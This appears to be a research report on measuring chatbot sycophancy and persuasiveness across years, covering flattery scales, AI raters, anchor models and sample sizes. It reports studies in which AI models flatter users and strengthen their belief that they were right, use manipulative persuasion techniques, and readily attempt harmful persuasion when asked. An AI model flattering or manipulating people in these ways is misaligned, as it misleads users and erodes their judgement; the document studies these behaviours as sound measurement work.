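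The title's claim that warnings don't change sycophancy's influence is stronger than the evidence. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the margin of error ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the plain warning, the margin allows an improvement of up to 0.19 in how right people felt and 0.17 in their willingness to repair the conflict, so both results are inconclusive. The warning that mentioned harms had no meaningful benefit for willingness to repair by this standard, but its result for feeling in the right was inconclusive. The warnings' estimated effects on feeling in the right were also not much smaller than those on objectivity, although only the effects on objectivity were statistically significant.

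The table makes the contrast clearer by setting the plain warning's effect on each measure beside that of flattery itself. The flattery effects come from Cheng and colleagues' live study, which compared a flattering version of GPT-4o with a fault-finding one, using the same questions. The warning's effects are converted into scale points using standard deviations estimated from Cheng and colleagues' margins of error, so the last two columns are rough.

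| Measure | Effect of flattery | Effect of the warning | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.45 | −0.30 | about two-thirds |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | −0.30 | about half |
| Performance trust | +0.43 | −0.16 | about a third |
| Willingness to repair | −0.49 | +0.11 | about a quarter |
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | −0.13 | about an eighth |

The warning appears to have undone most of the extra moral trust but little of the extra self-righteousness. Within the margins of error, though, it could have undone as much as about 30% of the effect on feeling in the right and two-thirds of the effect on willingness to repair. The comparison also combines two samples, and part of the apparent effect of flattery may come from the other chatbot criticising people.

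Suppose that news coverage does gradually what the banner did at once. A laboratory tests the same model twice, two years apart, and finds that moral trust has fallen by 0.3 points and that fewer people want to use the model again. People still leave the conversation almost as sure as before that they were in the right, so the influence that makes flattery harmful has barely changed. The drop in ratings would be mimicry, because it makes the same model look less influential. Masking would occur if a new model flattered more but got the same trust ratings as the old one because people had become warier.

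General awareness of flattery may work differently from a banner that stays on the screen throughout a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some evidence on this. Participants said which way they were leaning before making choices such as how much money to invest or give to a stranger. Talking to an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people leaning opposite ways closer together by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was almost the same whether or not people saw sycophancy as a downside of AI (p = 0.89).

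When the chatbot was instructed to support people's leaning, those concerned about sycophancy may have resisted more (p = 0.06), but the evidence was much weaker without the researchers' statistical adjustments (p = 0.33). People chose their own attitudes to AI, so neither comparison isolates the effect of awareness.

### Three kinds of flattery in one score

Many studies ask only one or two questions about flattery. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a longer measure using three Prolific samples totalling 877 people. Raters read a conversation between another person and a chatbot, then scored statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers kept eight of the original 30 statements, in three groups, or facets.

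| Facet | Statements | Example | Correlation with trust (Studies 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 3 | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 3 | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | 2 | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24 and 0.25 |

The scale easily separates extremes. In Study 2, a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter averaged 4.09, against 2.70 for one instructed to challenge the user (d = 2.32). In Study 3, with new raters and other conversations from the same collection, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92 (d = 1.57). The gap shrank by about a quarter in points, although the two chatbots had the same kinds of instructions. The change in conversations or the change in raters could be responsible, but it's impossible to tell which from the published averages.

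Raters who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less, while those who saw more excitement trusted it more. The total score can hide this difference. If a new model scores 1 point lower on each of the three obsequiousness statements and 1.5 points higher on each of the two excitement statements, its total stays the same. But people would probably trust it more, and it would agree with them as readily as before. Laboratories should therefore report the three facets separately.

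Trust is also a poor substitute for a flattery score. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote answers at five levels, from critical to gushing, and had 1,003 people rate them. Trust rose and then fell as the answers became more flattering, so a fall in trust could mean that a chatbot has become too flattering or too cold. This rise and fall may explain why Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery to fault-finding, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary, already agreeable one.

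Rehani and colleagues used outside raters, which avoids the problem of the chatbot flattering the people who judge it. But outsiders may notice flattery that the person in the conversation would miss, so their scores are better evidence of what the text is like than of how it feels to receive it. Outsiders' standards can also change over the years.

### Whether a score means the same thing each year

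A scale has measurement invariance if people in different groups or years who see the same amount of flattery give the same answers on average. Psychologists usually test this in three steps. They check whether the two groups or years match in which statements group together, how fast each statement's score rises as flattery increases, and what average score each statement gets at a given level of flattery. Averages from two years are comparable only if all three match.

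Rehani and colleagues report no such test. They found the same three facets in Studies 2 and 3, which is encouraging but bears mainly on the first step. Yu and Rau's methods include a check that the six statements in their scale belong together, but no test of whether the scale works the same way in different groups or years. Both scales date from 2026, so they have had little time to become outdated.

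A reliable scale can still miss a change in how people rate. Answers to the eight statements in Rehani and colleagues' scale are highly consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.86 in Study 2 and 0.83 in Study 3, where 1 is perfect). If every rater in 2028 added half a point to every answer, the reliability would not change. The usual invariance test would also miss the shift, because it compares statements with one another and all of them would have moved by the same amount. Only ratings of the same stored conversations would reveal it.

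Ratings on some statements look more likely to shift than others. Raters can check "Disagreed with A's points" against the text, but their rating of "excessive flattery" depends on how much flattery they consider normal. One of Yu and Rau's statements seems even more likely to shift. It says that the assistant would have agreed "even if my actions were clearly in the wrong", which is almost what people read in Ibrahim and colleagues' banner. Someone who has read about sycophancy could agree with that statement regardless of the answer they were rating.

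Laboratories can look for this problem without waiting years by showing the same conversations to people who have heard of chatbot sycophancy and people who haven't, and asking about awareness only after the ratings. If the people who have heard of it give higher scores for "excessive flattery" but the same scores for "disagreed", the flattery scores probably depend on awareness. The groups will also differ in age, education and AI use, so researchers would need to compare people who are similar in those ways.

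### When flattery becomes rarer

People can widen a category as examples of it become rarer. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time. When the researchers reduced the number of blue dots, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rarer. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to be consistent removed the effect.

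If developers make their models less flattering, people may start to count ordinary politeness as flattery. In an invented example, raters read 100 answers from each model and mark those they find flattering.

| | Gushing answers | Warm answers | Plain answers | Marked as flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, earlier raters | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 (gushing only) |
| New model, later raters | 5 | 15 | 80 | 20 (gushing and warm) |
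| Old model, later raters | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 (gushing and warm) |

The new model gushes only a quarter as often, yet both published scores are 20%. The bottom row shows that later raters would have marked 40% of the old model's answers, so the model part of the change is −20 points and the people part is +20. A developer who saw only the published scores might abandon a training method that had worked.

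People could also come to count fewer things as flattery. If every popular chatbot praised its users, raters might stop noticing any praise that wasn't gushing, and a model that flattered more than its predecessor could get the same score.

None of the work discussed here has tested whether this happens with flattery. The 2018 experiments changed what people saw within a session, while chatbots change over months and people see only some of their answers. The effect is most plausible among raters who judge answers all day, since their sense of what is normal comes largely from the models they are judging.

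### AI raters as a fixed yardstick

News coverage and fatigue with compliments can change how people score flattery, but they don't affect an AI model's scores. Conlon and Schwardmann used one such model, Claude Sonnet 4, to compare 54 models from eight companies, along with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the two in their experiment. Each model answered 60 opening messages in which someone described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the arguments for and against that leaning.

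Every model gave more arguments in favour than against. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided, but since 2024 one-sidedness has risen only slightly, and the rise could be chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, the researchers calculate that models would take 10.1 years to become as one-sided as the extra-sycophantic chatbots in their experiment. Their two other measures, agreement and flattering language, showed no significant trend either.

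Because one rater judged all the models, changes in public awareness can't have created or hidden a trend. The result is good evidence against a steep rise, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. In 24.4% of cases, the rater found no arguments on either side and the researchers entered an even split, which could have made the models look more alike. The messages were about choices such as investments and bets, so flattery about people's characters or relationships might have followed a different trend.

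AI raters and people don't use the scales in the same way, however. Four research assistants scored some of the same conversations as Claude Sonnet 4, on scales from 1 to 9. These are the averages for the ordinary chatbot:

| | Human raters | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Agreement | 5.8 | 7.5 |

If a laboratory used people as raters in its first study and Claude in its second, measured agreement would rise by 1.7 points even if the chatbot stayed the same. That is larger than the difference of about 1.2 points that human raters saw between the ordinary and extra-sycophantic chatbots.

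Rehani and colleagues also used GPT-4, Gemini and Claude to rate 838 conversations. All three separated the flattering chatbot from the challenging one even more sharply than people had (d from 4.47 to 5.09), and the researchers concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do. That is true for telling extremes apart. But on excitement, the two chatbots' scores differed by about 0.4 points when people rated them and by 1.9 to 2.2 points when the models did. The models may have detected that one chatbot was sycophantic and scored it high on everything. They also gave it between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5 overall, which leaves almost no room to score a more sycophantic chatbot higher.

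The AI rater can also change, because a laboratory may have to replace a retired model, as with the graders used for screening. Claude gave the challenging chatbot a score of 2.34 and Gemini gave it 2.77 on the same conversations, so changing raters could look like a change in flattery. A later team may not know which rater to use, because Rehani and colleagues name GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their methods, but GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in their discussion.

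Scores might also depend on the other answers in a batch. Yu and Rau gave their AI raters many answers at once and told them to judge each in isolation, because comparisons could affect the scores. If a rater doesn't follow that instruction, a mildly flattering answer could score higher among blunt answers than among gushing ones.

The safest AI rater is a model that the laboratory can download and keep. If the laboratory has to change raters, it should have the old and new ones score the same stored conversations while both are still available. It should compare their scores separately for mild and strong flattery, since one correction may not suit both. It should also have people score some of the conversations each time, because a fixed AI rater can detect changes in the text but can't show whether today's users find it flattering.

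Some measures don't require anyone to judge whether a response is flattering. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The community's verdicts are stored and don't change, so a later team can use the same posts. But the posts have been public for years, and a newer model may score better because its training data included the verdicts.

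## Re-test an old model on new participants

Raters can score the same stored posts and conversations year after year. Persuasion is harder to track because researchers measure a change in the participants, and those from the last study have already been through the experiment. But a laboratory can give new participants a stimulus it has tested before, called an anchor. The most useful anchor is usually the previous model.

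In each new study, the software randomly assigns everyone who arrives to the new model, the old model or a control group. All three groups run in the same weeks and at the same hours, with the same instructions and topics. The researchers then make two comparisons:

- The new model against the old model, both in this study, gives the part of the change that comes from the model.
- The old model's effect in this study against its effect in the earlier study gives the part that comes from the people.

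Suppose a lab measured an effect of 10 points for its old model in 2026. In 2028, its new model scores 11 and the old one scores 8. The new model is therefore 3 points more persuasive than the old one, and the old one moves the 2028 participants 2 points less than it moved those in 2026.

The first comparison doesn't need a control group, because subtracting the same control result from both models' results wouldn't change the difference between them. The second comparison does, because opinions can shift by different amounts in different years even without persuasion.

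A laboratory can repeat this with every release, re-testing the previous model each time, and add up the gaps, but the uncertainty grows with each gap added. If each gap has a margin of error of 1.4 points, the sum of four gaps has a margin of 2.8. Each gap also depends on who took part that year. Including the same anchor model in every study, alongside the previous model, gives a direct check on the total.

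### How many people it takes

The number of participants needed depends on the residual standard deviation, which is how much final answers vary between people after adjusting for their first answers. The figures below assume a residual standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a 5% significance test, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

For two models tested together, the number of people in each group is:

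2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ (gap in points)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 1,570 people per group.

Measuring drift takes twice as many participants as measuring a single effect. Drift is the difference between two effects, and each effect is the difference between a persuaded group and a control group, so the estimate includes random variation from four groups instead of two.

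| Difference to detect | People per group, two models tested together | People per group, drift between two studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 3.5 points | 510 | 1,030 |
| 5 points | 250 | 500 |

To detect both a 2-point gap and a 2-point drift, a study needs 3,140 people with the old model, 3,140 in the control group and about 1,050 with the new model, for a total of about 7,330. The new-model group can be smaller because the old-model group is so large. Paying each person £3 for a 15-minute conversation, a rate of £12 an hour, would cost about £22,000 before the platform's fee.

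Detecting a drift of 1 point would take 25,120 people in the old-model and control groups alone, nearly half of Prolific's active British pool in July 2026.

A small first study limits the precision of every later comparison. If it had 500 people per group, its effect has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and adding participants to the re-test doesn't reduce that. Even a very large re-test would have an 80% chance of detecting drift only if the drift were at least 3.5 points. A lab that expects to run a series of re-tests should therefore make the first study large.

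### What can serve as an anchor

| Anchor | What stays the same | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model version | The model that replies | Developers retire models, and an old model's knowledge goes out of date |
| Stored single messages | Every word | Participants have nobody to argue with |
| Stored conversations | Every word on both sides | Readers can't reply |
| Old human-written arguments | Every word | Topics and writing styles age |
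| Simple scripted program | The rules it follows | It may be too weak to reveal a change |

Re-testing a frozen model comes closest to measuring what the laboratory wants to measure, but requesting a model by the same name may not return the same model. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, requested "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" from OpenAI's service and recorded which dated versions those names referred to at the time. The same request a year later could return a different version.

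The safest choice is a model that the laboratory can download and keep. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of about 6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When their reward model chose its replies, the effect rose to about 9 points. That combination would make a better reference point, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, so the laboratory could lose access to it.

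A stronger anchor helps because the same percentage decline in its effect is larger in points, and so takes fewer people to detect. If people became 30% harder to persuade, the effect of a 9-point anchor would fall by 2.7 points and that of a 6-point anchor by 1.8. Detecting the drop would take about 1,700 people per group with the 9-point anchor and about 3,900 with the 6-point anchor.

An old model also lacks information about recent events. Researchers can add news to its instructions, as Jones and Bergen did in their tests, but new participants then interact with a slightly different system than earlier participants did.

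Stored messages avoid most of these problems and cost very little to show again. But researchers can't use them to detect changes in how people behave in conversation, such as a growing habit of arguing with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so a good part of the effect comes from the live exchange.

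Topics go out of date whichever kind of anchor is used. For example, a message in favour of a policy reads oddly once the policy has become law. To prepare for this, a laboratory can store messages on many topics and compare the two years only on topics where people's starting opinions are still similar.

Stored conversations are better suited to re-testing ratings than persuasion, because a new reader can judge a chat but can't take part in it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gave new readers 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment in which people had chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was human. The readers judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real humans. In the live chats, people had judged the real humans to be human 66% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4. This reversal could have occurred because the readers were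 different people or because they couldn't ask questions, so a laboratory should compare readers only with other readers.

Old human arguments remain available even if developers retire old models. Writing new ones for each study would cover current topics, but human writing also changes over time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained an existing method for detecting AI text on scientific abstracts from 2010. It estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when the true share was close to zero, because the style of human abstracts had changed since 2010.

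Ren and colleagues also point out that recent text may not be written by humans, and that making sure it is can require paying writers and finding ways to stop them from using AI. If a chatbot helped write the "human" arguments in a 2026 study, AI's lead over people would appear to have shrunk.

### ELIZA in three Turing tests

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen included it in three successive Turing tests, in which people chat by text and judge who is human. They used it to check that the judges could recognise a crude program, but it can also serve as a fixed reference for comparing judges across the tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports the first test, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the third.

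| Test | Participant pool | Task | How often people took ELIZA for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Visitors to a public website, recruited on social media | Judge one partner | 22% of 171 games |
| 2024 | Prolific, one game each | Judge one partner | 22% |
| 2025 | Students at UC San Diego | Choose between two partners | 18% of 60 games |
| 2025 | Prolific | Choose between two partners | 27% of 73 games |

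ELIZA's rate was 22% in 2023, 22% in 2024 and an average of 23% across the two groups in 2025. These similar rates are weak evidence that people had not changed. The margin of error for the 2024 figure runs from 15% to 31%. Many of the 2023 players played several games, and in their first games ELIZA's rate was 15%. Everyone in 2024 played once, so the fairest comparison is between that 15% and the 22% in 2024, a rise that could be due to chance. The 2025 test also set a different task, because judges had to decide which of two partners was the human.

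The 2025 test is the most useful guide to choosing an anchor. The researchers ran the same experiment on students and then on participants from Prolific, with slightly different instructions for the language models. Some models got only brief instructions, while others were told to play a young, slangy character. All six AI systems fooled the Prolific participants more often, but the size of the increase varied widely.

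| AI system | Students | Prolific | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 16.7% | 25.4% | 8.7 |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 9.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, brief instructions | 26.4% | 47.1% | 20.7 |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 27.7% | 42.1% | 14.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, in character | 45.4% | 64.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.5, in character | 69.2% | 75.5% | 6.3 |

The gap was smallest for the systems that people nearly always recognised and for the one that fooled most people. Chance explains some of the variation, but the pattern makes sense. ELIZA fooled few people in either group, so better judges could avoid only a few more mistakes.

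A laboratory that used ELIZA as its only anchor would have estimated a 9-point difference between the pools, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true difference could have been zero. LLaMA in character showed a 19-point difference, which is too large to be chance. An anchor should therefore score near the middle of the scale, and two anchors of different strength are better than one.

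GPT-3.5 is a misleading baseline for comparing participants in the 2023 and 2024 tests, probably because the model changed between them. The 2024 test used a version that OpenAI released after the first test. GPT-3.5 fooled people in 14% of 28 games in 2023, with the most successful set of instructions, and in 50% of games in 2024, with adapted instructions. The other results give little sign that people had become much easier to fool in less than a year. ELIZA's rate stayed at 22%, people recognised real humans about equally often (66% and 67%), and GPT-4's rate rose only from 50% to 54%.

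### Comparisons borrowed from an earlier study

Researchers sometimes replace a missing comparison group with people from an older experiment. When Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 in their follow-up quiz, they had no time to recruit human persuaders, so they compared it with those from their first study. They limited the comparison to the two question types that both quizzes contained.

On those questions, quiz takers followed DeepSeek to the wrong answer 34.7% of the time and human persuaders 28.2% of the time, a lead of 6.5 points. The comparison had to be limited to those questions. Across the whole first quiz, people had followed human persuaders to the wrong answer 35.4% of the time, and DeepSeek would have shown no lead over that figure.

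The choice of questions can't correct for differences between the two groups of quiz takers. The lead has a margin of error of about 5.1 points. If the second group was just 1.4 points more willing to follow wrong answers from anyone, the margin of error around the corrected lead would include zero. Liu and colleagues call another of their comparisons across the two studies exploratory because they did not randomly assign people between them, and the same caution applies here.

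Both quizzes had a group who worked alone, but the groups' published averages, 70.2% and 75.3%, can't show whether people in the second study knew more, because the two quizzes had different mixes of questions. Comparing the groups on identical questions would show only whether knowledge had changed, not whether people had become easier or harder to persuade.

GPT-4o is a more informative case because its August 2024 release appeared in all three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. That makes it an anchor, although they didn't present it as one. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its written message, which implies about 7.2 points for the message and about 10.1 for the conversation. In the third experiment, the same release moved people by 8.6 points.

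This drop of 1.5 points doesn't necessarily mean that people had become harder to persuade. Part of the first experiment used only ten issues, which the researchers had chosen partly because public support for them was moderate, while the third drew on 697. Without a re-test, the March 2025 release, which scored 11.8 points in the third experiment, would have looked only 1.7 points more persuasive than the older release had been in the first. The direct comparison found a difference of 3.5 points, about twice as large.

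The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with expert humans, used GPT-4o again, but their results can't extend this series because too much of the procedure had changed. The version of GPT-4o may also have been different. The 2025 paper gives dates for its two releases, while the main text of the 2026 paper refers only to "ChatGPT-4o".

The 2026 experiments are still sound evidence of how GPT-4o compares with newer models, because all the models were tested on the same participant pool under the same rules. To also test whether people had changed since 2025, the researchers could have given some participants the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, with its 2025 instructions and issues, and added a matching control group. About 1,030 people in each group would have been enough to detect a drift of 3.5 points, provided the 2025 groups were at least as large.

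### Whether developers re-test older models

At least one developer has reported testing both a new model and its predecessor on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 Prolific participants in Britain. Some talked with a model that was instructed to change their minds and could use manipulative techniques, and the others read flashcards. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

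That is close to the right design, but the report doesn't state whether the researchers tested the two models at the same time. Of the 610 participants, 421 were in the manipulation condition and 189 were in the flashcard condition. If the 421 were split evenly between the two models, each had about 210.

On an attitude scale like the one assumed above, a study with groups of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about 5.5 points or more. It would have a 43% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the two GPT-4o releases. The report's summary that Gemini 3 Pro "shows no significant uplift versus prior models" is therefore compatible with a meaningful increase. With 1,570 people per model, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, and a result near zero would be much more reassuring.

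The later paper by Akbulut and colleagues had over 16 times as many participants but tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't show a change between models. The researchers published their protocols and materials, which makes a future re-test easier. Other teams may need those materials to repeat the original procedure, since Google DeepMind (2026) says it will keep refining its methods. Results from a refined test can be compared with earlier ones only if the test includes an old model.

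Later releases may come with less information. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran its safety tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a quick summary of them. Other developers also report on manipulation, including xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it. The useful details in any such document are the exact version of the older model, the dates when people talked to each model, the number of people per model and the margin of error for the difference.

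Some comparisons avoid participant drift by measuring what models do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post from the research group FAR.AI, counts how often models, when asked, try to persuade someone of something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in 35% of cases across topics such as torture and human trafficking, while Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time.

This is strong evidence that the newer model refuses less, but it doesn't show that the model's arguments work better. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. In Google DeepMind's simulations, Gemini 3 Pro also used more manipulative techniques than its predecessor, without a clear increase in its effect on people.

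### Reading a trend that has no anchor

Most published trends have no anchor, and a reader can't add one afterwards. It is still possible to judge whether a trend is too large for changes in the people or the procedure to explain:

1. Check that the change is larger than the combined margin of error of the two studies.
2. List the differences between the studies that could have pushed the result in the same direction as the trend.
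3. Estimate the largest plausible size of each, using experiments where they exist.
4. Add these up. The trend survives only if it is larger than the total.

Differences that push the other way don't belong in the total, because they can only have made the trend look smaller.

The two sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make a good test case. The four models in their third 2025 experiment moved participants by an average of 10.0 points, and the AI models in 2026 moved a new group by about 12.9. The difference of about 2.9 points could mean that leading models became more persuasive in a year.

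| Difference that could create a false rise | Largest plausible size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In 2026, models always used the most effective strategy | 1.2 points | In 2025, that strategy scored 10.6, against 9.4 for the average condition |
| Hundreds of issues became ten | 1.5 points | The change in GPT-4o's effect between the first and third experiments of 2025 |
| The control group had a neutral chat | 1 point | A guess |
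| Chatbots filled in some of the ratings | 1 point | The most that chatbots could add if they supplied 1% of ratings |
| People had come to trust chatbots more | Unknown | No experiment measures it |

The known items add up to 4.7 points, so subtracting them more than cancels the 2.9-point rise. The models may well have improved, but these two figures aren't enough to establish it.

Adding up the largest values is a strict test, because some of the differences probably cancelled each other out. A rough comparison with real cases suggests that the total of 4.7 points is still plausible. GPT-4o's effect changed by 1.5 points within a few months, and the estimated effect of Chen and colleagues' minimum-wage advertisement fell by 3.8 points when they reweighted it for a later audience.

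The exercise is still useful when an item, such as growing trust in chatbots, has no known limit. If the rise had been 8 points, the items with known limits would have left 3.3 points unexplained. The reader could then ask whether people had become so much more trusting that an unchanged model would move them by 3.3 points more. A reader who finds that implausible can accept the trend, but should state that assumption when reporting it.
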